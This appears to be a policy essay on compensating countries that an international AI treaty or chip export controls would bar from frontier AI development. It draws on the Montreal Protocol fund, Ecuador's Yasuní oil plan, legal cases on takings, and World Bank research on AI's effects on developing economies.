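Scher and colleagues leave out payments because they expect most countries to join once their leaders understand the danger. Anyone who believes superintelligence would kill everybody has reason enough to sign. They say the coalition could encourage reluctant countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. They think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years. A country with such a developer could therefore ask a high price, particularly if its government thought the danger exaggerated.

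### Restraint for a limited time

A treaty of this kind would probably be temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a computing limit like Scher and colleagues', with NATO's members and China as signatories, and asks when they should relax it. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

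Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Payment isn't one of these criteria, but his argument affects how it should work. If the limit is temporary, regular payments make more sense than one large sum, because they compensate a country for each period in which it holds back. A country that received everything at the start could take the money and leave the agreement.

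The notice period matters for the same reason. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make a departing country give up its large chip clusters. Finke suggests four months, because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and the remaining members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. With quarterly payments, the other members would lose little if one left. The recipient takes a bigger risk, because it could not bring back engineers who had emigrated or rebuild companies that had closed in four months.

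Finke also assumes that members can't switch off one another's data centres, so they would keep their word mainly to protect their reputations. He thinks a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, but he is uncertain whether they would. A regular payment would give the recipients another reason to stay in the agreement.

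### Who gets paid, and how much

Under the bargaining view, a country's price lies between the least it would accept and the most others would pay. The least it would accept is what it expects to gain by building frontier AI, minus the value of the extra safety it would enjoy if it stopped. The most others would pay is what its restraint is worth to them.

Suppose country A could soon build a frontier system. Country B is as large and as rich as A but has no prospect of building one. Country C is identical to A, except that the leading states have cut off its chip supply, reducing its chance of success to a fifth of A's. The figures in this example are invented.

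| Country | Expected gain from going ahead, per year | Extra safety for itself if it stops | Least it would accept | Most others would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: could build soon | 10 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 50 billion |
| B: no prospects | none | none | nothing | nothing |
| C: like A, but cut off from chips | 2 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.4 billion | 10 billion |

A could receive between 7 and 50 billion dollars, depending on each side's patience and negotiating skill. At the top of that range it would receive five times what it gave up, whereas compensation would cover only its loss.

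Country C gave up the same ambitions as A but would settle for a fifth of the price, because the leaders had weakened its bargaining position before making an offer. Compensation would instead depend on what C would have had without interference, so cutting off its chip supply wouldn't reduce its claim.

China has the strongest bargaining position among the restricted nations, because its companies are already close behind the American ones. France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, whose companies have been trying to catch up, could also ask for something in return for agreeing. So could places that control part of the supply chain, even if they have little hope of building frontier AI themselves. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about nine tenths of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues would let countries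 with this kind of leverage join the Executive Council, which would compensate them with power.

Poor countries with no AI prospects would get very little. They might still be able to sell a promise not to host projects that every other country had banned. A company could employ engineers in one country to run chips in another, so a government with cheap electricity could offer to host such a project. Its promise not to would have some value, as would a tax haven's promise to change its laws. But a dozen countries might be able to host the same project, and the leading AI countries would have to get all of them to agree, so each could hold out for a high price or be frightened into accepting a low one.

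### Paying for threats

In the table, the country that could do the most damage gets the most money. If governments expect such payments, some may start AI projects in order to be paid to stop them.

Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its carbon market let rich countries earn credits by paying factories in countries such as China and India to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth many times what it cost to destroy the gas, so factories had a reason to make more refrigerant than they could sell, just to have more waste to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

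A treaty could avoid this by paying only for projects that existed on a fixed date. It could also offer every member the same terms, as the nuclear treaty does, so that no country gains by appearing more dangerous. But a fixed date favours countries that moved early, and a uniform offer may be too small for a country like A and larger than necessary for one that would have signed anyway.

Kingston considers it extortion when victims have to pay a polluter to stop, and would presumably dislike some of these payments too. Whether they amount to extortion depends partly on what the country would have done without the offer of money. A Brazilian government that wants an AI industry for the sake of jobs is giving up something it values, so it is reasonable to pay it. A government that restarts a reckless project whenever a payment is due is extorting money. Outsiders may be unable to tell the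 two cases apart, and the leaders may decide that safety is worth paying for in either case.

### When an offer becomes coercion

Leading states can also behave badly. Dennis and colleagues describe how one might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its lead. The country that signs receives the promised benefit but is worse off than if the leading state had never restricted the technology.

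Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion helps to distinguish offers from threats. He compared a proposal with what would happen in the normal course of events, or with what morality requires. The proposal is an offer if accepting it would make you better off than that baseline, and a threat if refusing it would make you worse off. A doctor who proposes to treat a stranger's illness for a fee is making an offer, but if she caused the illness in order to sell the cure, she is making a threat.

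By this test, an American proposal to supply a restricted nation with chips in return for inspections is an offer if there are good safety reasons for withholding uninspected chips, and a threat if the controls exist to protect American companies or to gain leverage. The treaty of Scher and colleagues raises the same question. They can reasonably defend refusing AI chips to outsiders, whom nobody would be monitoring. Restrictions on more ordinary chips are harder to defend, though Scher and colleagues might reply that a determined government could use such chips for AI.

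The bargaining view was supposed to avoid arguments about what countries owe each other, but Nozick's test brings some of them back, because we can't tell whether a payment is generous or coercive without knowing what the country was entitled to beforehand. An agreement obtained by cutting off a country's trade may also be worth less, because its government will look for ways out. Dennis and colleagues suggest involving poorer countries in the design of any scheme, which might catch the worst terms before anyone signs but wouldn't give those countries much more bargaining power.

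### Benefits that can be taken back

A country that gives up its own AI in return for access to foreign AI becomes more dependent on the supplier. Dennis and colleagues point out that the supplier could then threaten to cut off access unless the country changed an unrelated policy. If the supplier broke its promise, the country could be more vulnerable than if it had never made the deal.

Ukraine's experience illustrates both sides of this. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear warheads left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. In return, Russia was to supply fuel for its power stations, the United States was to help pay for dismantling the missiles, and both countries, along with Britain, promised to respect its borders. Russia delivered the fuel, but in 2014 it broke its promise and seized Crimea.

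A restricted nation should therefore prefer compensation that nobody can take back. A supplier can switch off access to a model overnight, but it cannot take back a power station or money already spent on universities. Downloadable models are also permanent, which makes them valuable to the recipient but raises concerns about misuse.

Where payments have to continue for years, the leaders could bind themselves in advance by depositing ten years of payments with a neutral bank. The bank would release a part each year unless inspectors found that the recipient had broken the agreement. A leader that walked out would forfeit the rest. Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to enforce the treaty itself, which their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's data centres, or they could put important facilities in other countries,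 which could seize them if either power withdrew.

No such device is completely secure, because a government can break its promises and accept the loss. If AI gave one country overwhelming military and economic power, losing a deposit would matter little to it. That risk is greater under O'Keefe's scheme, in which the leaders could continue developing frontier AI while others held back, than under a treaty that stops everyone. A country holding back under O'Keefe's scheme would therefore be sensible to ask for most of its payment early, although Finke's concern about members leaving is a reason to pay later. A schedule in which each side gives up a little at a time would reduce the risk for both.

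### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced most CFCs. China and India used little per person but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and neither joined at first. If they had expanded production, they could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

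India made a polluter-pays argument that the rich countries had done the damage and shouldn't ask it to pay for the repair. The rich countries didn't accept that they owed a debt, but in 1990 they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Its budget for the first three years was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. The extra money was meant to bring in two countries that were able to wreck the agreement. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

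Industrialised members contribute to the fund according to the UN scale of assessments, with adjustments. Governments set the total every three years after experts estimate what is needed, and for 2024 to 2026 they agreed on 965 million dollars. Donors have contributed more than 4 billion dollars since the fund began. Rich and poor countries have the same number of seats on the committee that spends the money.

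The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment and a more expensive coolant, the fund pays the difference after deducting any savings. It has refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, so that companies could not profit by building new factories that used the chemicals. It has sometimes come closer to paying for lost business, as in 1999, when it agreed to give China 150 million dollars and India 82 million to end their CFC production.

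Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and the treaty acknowledges that their ability to do so depends on receiving the promised money and technology. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, much as Scher and colleagues propose to do with chips. Every country eventually joined. The treaty has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

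The fund shows that countries can agree on a payment while disagreeing about the reason for it. India could regard the money as a debt owed by the rich countries, while the Americans could regard it as the price of an effective treaty. The Americans at first opposed the fund because they feared it would set a precedent for climate change, and under the final text it is without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental problems.

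This bargain was comparatively cheap, however, because India gave up a chemical but kept its refrigerator industry. A country that gives up frontier AI can only substitute foreign models, which may be good but don't provide the same industry. An AI fund that paid only incremental costs would cover inspections and changes to data centres, but not the companies that the country never got to create, which are most of what it has lost.

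### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador asked for payment for that kind of loss. Its president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon if other countries paid half of what the oil would have earned. The area, called ITT after the initials of its three oilfields, has extraordinarily varied wildlife and is home to indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders.

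Correa asked for 3.6 billion dollars over 13 years, half of what Ecuador would lose by not drilling. Ecuador would bear the other half itself, as its contribution to solving a shared problem. It estimated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was less than 9 dollars a tonne. The United Nations Development Programme managed the fund, and Ecuador promised contributors certificates that entitled them to their money back if it ever drilled.

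Contributions were voluntary. By August 2013 the fund had received about 13 million dollars, less than 0.4 per cent of the target, though donors had promised somewhat more. Correa abandoned the plan and blamed the rest of the world, and drilling began in 2016. In 2023 about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling without any payment, but the government has been slow to close the wells.

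Part of the trouble was that everyone would benefit from leaving the oil unburned, whether or not they contributed. Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but its development minister refused to pay into the fund, partly because other countries might then ask for money not to drill. This was the objection that payment rewards threats, and the scheme didn't address it, since Ecuador was offering its own deal with no common rule that other countries could join. Correa presented the payments as both a debt and a bargain, but he raised little because nobody accepted that they owed the debt and no single buyer wanted the oil left underground enough to pay for it.

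An agreement not to build frontier AI may find more willing buyers, because two or three leading states have a strong interest of their own in preventing new projects and might pay even if others didn't. But the price is much harder to set. Geologists could estimate the barrels under Yasuní, and traders quote oil prices every day, whereas nobody knows what a Malaysian frontier developer would have earned, or whether it would have succeeded. Ecuador could also change its mind later and still have the oil, but a country that stays out of AI for ten years may find that it has lost its chance.

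### The climate fund that admits no liability

In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of small island states, that industrialised countries should finance an insurance pool for damage from rising seas. Half of each country's contribution would depend on its national income and half on its emissions. Rich countries resisted such schemes for three decades, largely because they feared unlimited claims.

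Governments agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund, on the understanding that it involved no liability or compensation. It opened for pledges a year later. Contributions are voluntary, and developing countries particularly vulnerable to climate change can apply for money. The United States pledged 17.5 million dollars and left the fund's board in 2025.

The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2019 that climate damage that adaptation can't prevent would cost developing countries between 290 and 580 billion dollars a year by 2030. Negotiators for developing countries wanted the fund to hand out at least 100 billion a year by then. By the end of 2025 it had pledges of roughly 800 million dollars, had received only part of that, and had just invited its first applications, for 250 million.

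Denying liability made the fund possible, but it left the recipients with no basis for demanding a particular amount. They also had little to bargain with once the fund existed, because island states emit too little for a threat to raise their emissions or a promise to cut them to matter much. Their influence came from the votes and publicity of a large group of developing countries acting together. That was enough to get the fund created, but it has not been enough to get it filled.

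The fund pays for harm that has already happened, whereas an AI agreement would pay countries not to build frontier AI. Country A in the table can therefore do better than Vanuatu, since it has something to withhold until the money arrives. If the leading states insisted on the same denial of liability, Country A could accept it, provided the treaty fixed the amounts and dates of payment and released Country A from its promise if they didn't pay. Country B has nothing to withhold, so a denial of liability would take away its only argument.

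## What a restricted nation loses

Compensation requires measuring a nation's loss against a baseline, the situation with which we compare its position. An inducement doesn't, because two governments only have to agree on a price. The first-floor family in the flooded building has lost a bathroom only if it would otherwise have had one. If it had no savings and no plumber would give it credit, it has so far lost nothing to the ban. But the family might ask what it could have done with the cheap loans that the residents upstairs got for their bathrooms. Or its lease might promise every flat a bathroom, in which case its savings would be irrelevant.

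### Three baselines

The most natural way to measure a restricted nation's loss is to compare what it has built with what it would probably have built without the restriction, given the money, electricity and engineers it has. By this measure China has lost a good deal and Haiti nothing. The comparison isolates the effect of the restriction, much as a court tries to isolate the effect of an injury.

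The word "probably" causes trouble, though, because most restricted nations have much less than an even chance of reaching the frontier. Taken literally, it implies that they would have built nothing and so have lost nothing. English courts have dealt with small chances in two ways. In 1987 the House of Lords awarded nothing to a boy for a permanent disability that followed a hip injury, which a hospital had failed to diagnose for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding the disability, so he would probably have had it anyway. But in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman had reached the last 50 in a contest for 12 theatre jobs and missed the audition because the organiser didn't give her proper notice. The Court of Appeal let her keep 100 pounds for the lost chance, even though she would probably not have won a job.

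Chaplin's case is the better guide for AI. If 40 countries each had a 5 per cent chance of building a frontier system, two would succeed on average, but a rule that ignored small chances would compensate none of the 40.

The estimated loss also depends on the starting date. If negotiators ask what China would have built from November 2026 onwards, they start with a China that American chip controls had already held back for four years, and the United States pays less because its earlier restrictions worked. A fair comparison would start before the first of those controls.

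A more generous baseline is what the country could have built with the chances the leaders had. American companies could buy chips for their early models without permission, and no treaty limited the size of a training run. They also had rich investors, famous universities and engineers from all over the world. A restricted nation can reasonably ask for a comparison that includes the freedom to buy chips and train models of any size, since the restriction takes that away. It is harder to see why the comparison should include the investors and universities. If it did, the United States would owe Congo compensation for poverty that chip controls didn't cause, though somebody may owe Congo for that poverty for older reasons.

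The leaders also had the advantage of going first, which nobody can now give to a latecomer. But a latecomer can read what the leaders published and copy what worked.

The third baseline is the position the country has a right to, which can be better or worse than anything it would have achieved. If no country has a right to run a project that endangers others, a country that gives one up has lost nothing it had a right to. If every country has a right to one careful project, each restricted nation has lost that project. Economists can try to estimate what Malaysia would have built, but they can't settle what it had a right to build, and governments would certainly disagree about that.

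### A formula for the loss

Once the parties agree on a baseline, they can estimate the loss with a simple formula:

loss = (chance of reaching the frontier × value of getting there) − safety gained − access granted

The chance is the country's probability of having its own frontier developer under the chosen baseline. The value is what the country would earn from that developer beyond what it gets from using foreign systems. Safety gained is what a lower risk of accidents and attacks is worth to the country. Access granted is whatever the leading states provide as part of the same arrangement, such as chips for hospitals. Gains that users in the country would have had anyway don't count.

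Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the frontier and success would be worth 200 billion dollars. The chance is worth 10 billion. If the restriction gives the country added safety worth 4 billion and the leaders give it access worth 3 billion, its net loss is 3 billion. The table varies one figure at a time, with amounts in billions of dollars. All the amounts are invented.

| Case | Chance | Chance × value | Safety gained | Access granted | Loss |
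|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the frontier | 5% | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Close to the frontier | 50% | 100 | 4 | 3 | 93 |
| Far away, but in more danger | 5% | 10 | 12 | 3 | none |

When the chance is ten times higher, the loss is 31 times larger. The first two rows could describe the same country measured against two baselines, with a 5 per cent chance given its actual resources and a 50 per cent chance given everything the leaders had. In the third row the country has a net gain of 5 billion, so the leaders owe it nothing.

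Claims from countries with small chances are very sensitive to the estimate. With 7 billion to deduct, the country in the first row has lost something only if its chance was above 3.5 per cent. An expert who put the chance at 3 per cent would award nothing, and nobody can reliably tell 3 per cent from 5 per cent for an event of this kind. The claim of a country close to the frontier is much less sensitive. If the chance in the second row were 25 per cent instead of 50, the loss would still be 43 billion. A treaty might therefore do better to pay every country with a small chance the same modest sum and make detailed estimates only for the few that were close.

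The formula also assumes that the restriction reduces the chance to zero, as an effective treaty would, but chip controls only lower it. If they cut a country's chance from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the loss is three percentage points, worth 6 billion before any deductions. China is still building advanced models under the controls, so it has lost some time and market share, not the whole value of a frontier industry.

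That value may be smaller than people imagine, since even China's leading companies earn far less than their American rivals. A country that reached the frontier third or fourth might find that others had already taken most of the profits.

Trying also costs money. If the country in the first row had to spend 8 billion on the attempt, whether or not it succeeded, its expected gain would be 2 billion instead of 10, and the restriction would have saved it from a poor investment. But a failed project still has some value, because the engineers it trained may start companies that succeed at something else.

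The deduction for safety is the most doubtful part of the formula. If the leaders created the danger, a restricted country might argue that it was always entitled to be safe from their AI, so that safety shouldn't be subtracted from its compensation. Even if the leaders are blameless, deducting the full value of safety leaves the restricted nation exactly as well off as it would have been without the restriction, while New Zealand gets its extra safety without paying for it. Under the fair play argument, everyone who is safer would share the cost of the restraint. The country in the third row would then still receive something, although it has gained more than it gave up.

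### Dependence and standing

The formula can't capture some losses, such as dependence on foreign suppliers. Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* mentions that some AI companies had recently restricted access to certain models in India. An Indian investor thought this might push local start-ups towards models they could download and keep. A country could put a rough price on its dependence by estimating the cost of maintaining a reserve, such as a national data centre running open models. The reserve would protect a tax office from a sudden cut-off, but not from gradually falling behind.

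A nation's loss of standing is harder to price. A government may mind being on a list of countries that others don't trust with a technology, even if it had no plans to use it. Paying such a government could make the insult worse, since the payment confirms that the others regard the restriction as permanent. It may care more about having a vote on when the restriction ends, or about the United States and China facing the same limits.

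### Where poorer countries' gains come from

The formula may or may not capture much of what poorer countries stand to lose, depending on how AI would make them richer. They would lose a great deal from a ban on building frontier systems if the gains come mainly from building them, but may lose little if the gains come from using AI.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes the second view. It estimates what share of jobs AI could automate and what share it could make more productive. La Nación's *La paradoja del atraso* (2026) gives the results as S. Anukriti, who co-wrote the report, presented them. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at high risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries, partly because poorer countries have fewer accountants and more farm workers. But it could substantially raise productivity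 in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. These figures measure how well the technology's abilities match the tasks in each occupation, not how many people will lose their jobs or how many employers will buy the tools.

Developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap [AI's] benefits," World Bank chief economist Indermit Gill said, according to Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier. More basic problems hold them back now, such as the lack of reliable electricity in nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa.

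The World Bank expects rich countries to gain more from AI than developing countries because they use it more. Realtid's *Världsbanken* reports the Bank's estimate that, if present trends continue, AI could raise long-run growth from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in high-income countries. The increase in high-income countries would be three times as large.

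Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) are gloomier in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. They divide workers into those whose skills become more valuable alongside AI, those whom AI can replace, and less skilled workers whom it affects less (Infobae, *Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). Poorer countries have relatively few workers of the first kind, and may also struggle to pay for AI. If the supply of AI services is limited and rich countries can use them more productively, rich customers will bid up the price. The same amount of AI might cost an American a few days' income and someone in a low-income country hundreds or thousands of days' worth. In about half of the paper's simulated scenarios, the income gap between advanced and developing countries widened by at least 40 per cent.

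According to e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba*, simulations suggest that subsidising computing power for poor countries is a very inefficient remedy. The gap between rich and poor countries would still widen if rich countries gave away 5 per cent of their national income every year, many times what they now spend on aid. Faster transfer of foreign technology, know-how and management methods works much better.

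The economist Tyler Cowen objects that these results depend on odd assumptions. In the model, AI makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but farms no more productive, although farmers already use AI to predict rain and manage irrigation. He also doubts that Africa would soon have all the legal help it wants, since most people there can't afford a lawyer. The e15 column's point that a wider gap doesn't make anyone poorer matters more for compensation. If AI doubles incomes in New York and raises them by a quarter in Nairobi, Nairobi falls further behind but loses nothing compared with a world without AI.

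The finding about computing power affects the last term of the formula. A leading state that gave Malaysia $3 billion worth of computing time would want to deduct the full amount from what it owed, but the deduction should be smaller if Malaysian companies couldn't make good use of the time, because what counts is the value to the recipient.

### When investment stops crossing borders

Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model a cause of loss closer to the chip controls. In their model, political distance makes it more expensive to invest across borders between an economy advanced in AI and one that lags. AI needs specialised capital such as data centres, much of which the lagging economy gets from abroad. When that capital becomes more expensive, firms invest less, and some can't borrow enough to make up the difference.

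These estimates express the damage from fragmentation as the share of lifetime consumption that people would give up to avoid it. Moderate fragmentation, roughly the level since 2022, costs between 0.42 and 1.02 per cent, depending on how easily AI replaces workers. For someone who spends 20,000 pounds a year, that is 84 to 204 pounds a year for life. The lagging economy loses between 4 and 8.8 times as much as the advanced one. Within a country, the poorest fifth of households lose 2.5 times as much as the richest fifth, so a government that spent its compensation on its technology companies would miss many of the people who lost most.

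These results come from a model, not from observing any country. The two economies' losses differ because Toledo and Montes-Rojas assumed that the lagging economy had tighter limits on borrowing and a smaller share of AI capital. When they made the economies identical in a test, the losses were identical too. The size of the losses is also somewhat doubtful. With the parameter values they report, their formula makes cross-border investment only about 5 per cent more costly under extreme fragmentation than under none, yet they describe the cost as nearly quadrupling. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a tribunal shouldn't use the percentages to calculate a payment.

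An extension of the model adds a third group of countries, "connectors", which are on fairly good terms with both sides and profit as go-betweens. A connector gains 0.51 per cent of lifetime consumption when fragmentation is moderate and 0.72 per cent when it is somewhat worse, but almost nothing when it is extreme. Toledo and Montes-Rojas use Mexico as their example. Malaysia, which hosts data centres for customers from several blocs, may be in a similar position, and the American rules of November 2026 make that position harder to keep. How much Malaysia has lost again depends on the baseline. It has lost some business compared with October 2026. But some of that business existed only because the United States had made it hard for Chinese companies to buy chips at home, so Malaysia may have lost much less compared with a world that never had chip controls.

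### Building frontier AI or using it

None of this research estimates what a country loses when others bar it from frontier development. It does suggest that most poorer economies lose far more from lacking access, skills and investment than from lacking a frontier laboratory, which most of them could not build anyway. The World Bank points out that the planned investment of the big American cloud companies exceeds the economic output of many countries. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, adds that many governments are already deep in debt and have little to spend on AI industrial policies, while wider use of AI is within their reach.

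Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, reaches a related conclusion about a more extreme future, in which robots do most valuable work. He thinks the robots' owners would get rich, so poor countries should help their companies acquire as many AI-enhanced machines as they can. A country could do that with machines designed elsewhere, if other countries were willing to sell them.

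The form of a restriction matters as much as its existence. Chip controls can make it harder for a country to run models as well as train them, because companies use many of the same chips for both. A treaty that limited training but made it easier to buy chips for other purposes might leave a country like Indonesia better off than it is now. It might also ease the pressure that rich customers put on prices, since chips no longer needed for enormous training runs could serve ordinary users.

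This reasoning doesn't apply to China, or to middle-income countries with strong engineers and a real chance of competing. They would lose the profits and skills of an industry as well as access to its products. The World Bank thinks developing countries can do without trillion-dollar models, but it also warns that importing AI tools isn't enough, because countries have to adapt them to local languages and institutions. A computing limit low enough to stop a government from building a decent model in its own language would take away something useful that was far below the frontier.

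### What governments ask for

In September 2026, after Amodei and others called for a slower pace, unnamed sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Press Trust of India that there was "no reason" to pause the country's AI research, because India was not at the frontier. CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* reports that the ministry is focusing on applications and on models that suit Indian needs. Ravi Venkatesan, who runs an Indian policy institute, told CNA that for most Indian workers the risk was "too little diffusion, not too much". He said foreign companies would keep selling AI to Indian customers if Indian companies held back. India's technology services industry earned about 315 billion dollars in the last financial year, and its foreign clients already expect faster and cheaper work.

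The ministry sources meant only that other people's worries about frontier models gave India no reason to stop its own work, not that India would lose nothing under a frontier treaty. Their remark does suggest, though, that Indian officials don't currently see frontier development as the main goal.

In the same month, the BRICS group, whose 11 members include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Iran, issued a declaration at its New Delhi summit. As quoted in The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, it recognises the "immense opportunity" of AI for growth and calls for cooperation in "enhancing accessibility of AI resources", along with safety and energy efficiency. The quoted passage doesn't mention compensation or a right to build frontier systems. The next day Xi Jinping promised the other members help with open-source AI, large language models and training courses.

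So these governments are asking for access, which fits the economic evidence. But a joint declaration is weak evidence of what each member would claim. Several members are under American chip controls, while the United Arab Emirates gets chips on favourable terms and has little reason to sign a complaint. Governments also tend not to demand payment for giving something up until someone asks them to give it up.

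### A chance that comes later

India may not always be this far from the frontier. Kumari reports that the Indian company Sarvam, whose models have had up to 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), plans one with a trillion. The software entrepreneur Sridhar Vembu argues that India should keep its options open through basic research, not by matching American spending. The last step in the World Bank's advice is for countries to advance towards the frontier, which a permanent ban would prevent.

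Predictions about what a poor country will never manage have a mixed record. In the late 1960s the World Bank judged that South Korea wasn't ready for a large modern steelworks, and foreign lenders declined to finance one. The government built it anyway, partly with money from Japan's 1965 settlement over its colonial rule. The company, now called POSCO, began producing steel in 1973 and became one of the world's largest steelmakers. If South Korea had been barred from making steel in 1968 and compensated based on the Bank's view, it would have received almost nothing.

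One success doesn't show that such hopes are usually justified, and many state steelworks elsewhere lost money for decades. But it does show why the calculation should include the length of a restriction. Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the frontier within five years, but would have a 10 per cent chance within fifteen. If success is worth 200 billion dollars, then before any deductions a five-year restriction costs the country 2 billion and a fifteen-year restriction costs it 20 billion. The loss may also outlast the restriction. If the country's best engineers emigrate in the meantime and its chance settles at 4 per cent instead of 10, it will have lost another 12 billion by the time the restriction ends.

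A restricted country's chance of reaching the frontier also depends on what the leaders do. Under chip controls, the leaders keep improving their models, so a country that waits falls further behind each year. A treaty that stops everyone holds the frontier in place while the knowledge of how to reach it spreads, so a country could be closer to the frontier when the treaty ends than when it began. Negotiators couldn't foresee all of this, so the parties could agree to recalculate each country's chance every few years, using the progress of similar countries that the restriction didn't cover. If it covered all of them, the parties would mostly be guessing.

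## Whether states, firms or users should get the bill

Whether states, firms or users are billed for compensating restricted nations matters less than it seems, because part of a bill sent to one group usually ends up with the others. The leading governments could argue that companies should pay because they make the money. Companies could reply that governments wrote the restrictions, and both could point to the people who use the systems every day, many of whom pay nothing.

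### When a government has to pay for a restriction

The simplest reason for charging states is that, while a company can refuse to sell its own chips to Malaysia, only a government can stop every company from selling them. Property law offers a parallel. When a government takes a family's house to build a road, most legal systems make it compensate the family, even though the government has done nothing wrong. Everyone gets the road, so it would be unfair to leave the family with the loss. The US Supreme Court said in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Constitution's rule on compensation stops the government from making a few people bear "public burdens which, in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public".

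A restricted nation could similarly argue that whoever imposes the restriction should pay, because the nation has to stay out of frontier AI for everyone's safety. This restrictor-pays argument doesn't depend on who made AI dangerous or who profits from the exclusion.

But governments routinely forbid people to harm their neighbours without compensating them for the restriction. In 1915 the US Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a man's brickyard because its smoke and dust bothered people nearby. He said the land was worth about 800,000 dollars to a brickmaker and 60,000 to anyone else, and he received nothing. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered a landowner to cut down his red cedars, which carried a fungus that ruined apple trees. The Court held that the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the orchards, and could save the orchards because they mattered more to its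 economy. The owner could keep the timber, but the state paid nothing for the lost value of the living trees. A leading state would presumably argue that Brazil's AI projects, like the cedars, endanger others and can be stopped without compensation.

British policy on bird flu supports restricted nations' case better. When the disease reaches a farm, officials kill the whole flock, and the government pays the farmer only for the healthy birds. Killing them all protects other farms, but the healthy birds were not the problem. A government that wants frontier AI to build weapons is like a farmer with sick birds. Malaysia and Brazil are closer to the farmer with healthy ones, since American officials worry mainly about who might buy chips from them.

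Making the restrictor pay can also show how much it wants the restriction. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later the state banned building there to protect the coast. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a state that wipes out the whole value of someone's land must pay for it, unless existing law already forbade what the owner wanted to do. South Carolina ended up buying the plots and, once the cost of keeping them empty fell on the state instead of Lucas, sold them for building.

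However, a government may pay people it owes nothing. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it gave the slave owners 20 million pounds, about 40 per cent of the government's annual income, and the enslaved people nothing. Few people now think the owners deserved the money. Parliament paid them to accept abolition because they had enough influence to obstruct it.

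The comparisons with property and with the storm-damaged dock are both weaker for chip controls than for a treaty. American courts protect foreigners, and in 1931 the Supreme Court let a Russian company claim compensation for two ships whose building contracts the government had seized. But that company already had the contracts, whereas a Malaysian firm denied chips has lost only a purchase it hoped to make. Under a treaty, all the members are restrictors, including any country that closes its own project, so they would have to divide the bill among themselves.

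### Why governments make good debtors

Governments tend to outlast companies, which merge, move and go bankrupt. British taxpayers finished paying off the debt that included compensation to slave owners only in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. A restricted nation that expects payments for 20 years can't be confident that OpenAI or Anthropic will exist in its present form for that long. According to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned in its listing documents that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A firm that had just caused one would have nothing left to pay a restricted nation such as Malaysia.

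Governments can also sign treaties and enforce payment at home. If a company broke a promise to Indonesia, Indonesia would probably have to sue it in an American court. If the United States broke a treaty, Indonesia could complain to the other members, withhold its own cooperation or, where the treaty allowed it, go to an international court. A government can also tax everyone who profits from frontier AI on its territory, including chipmakers and cloud companies that never train a model.

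One weakness of billing states is that nobody can force a government to pay. An American president can sign a treaty, but Congress has to approve the money and may refuse. Some of the taxpayers who provide it will never have used a chatbot, while the companies that profited may contribute very little.

### A small number of producers

Charging the firms would put the cost on those who build the systems and earn the revenue. There are also few enough firms to make this practical.

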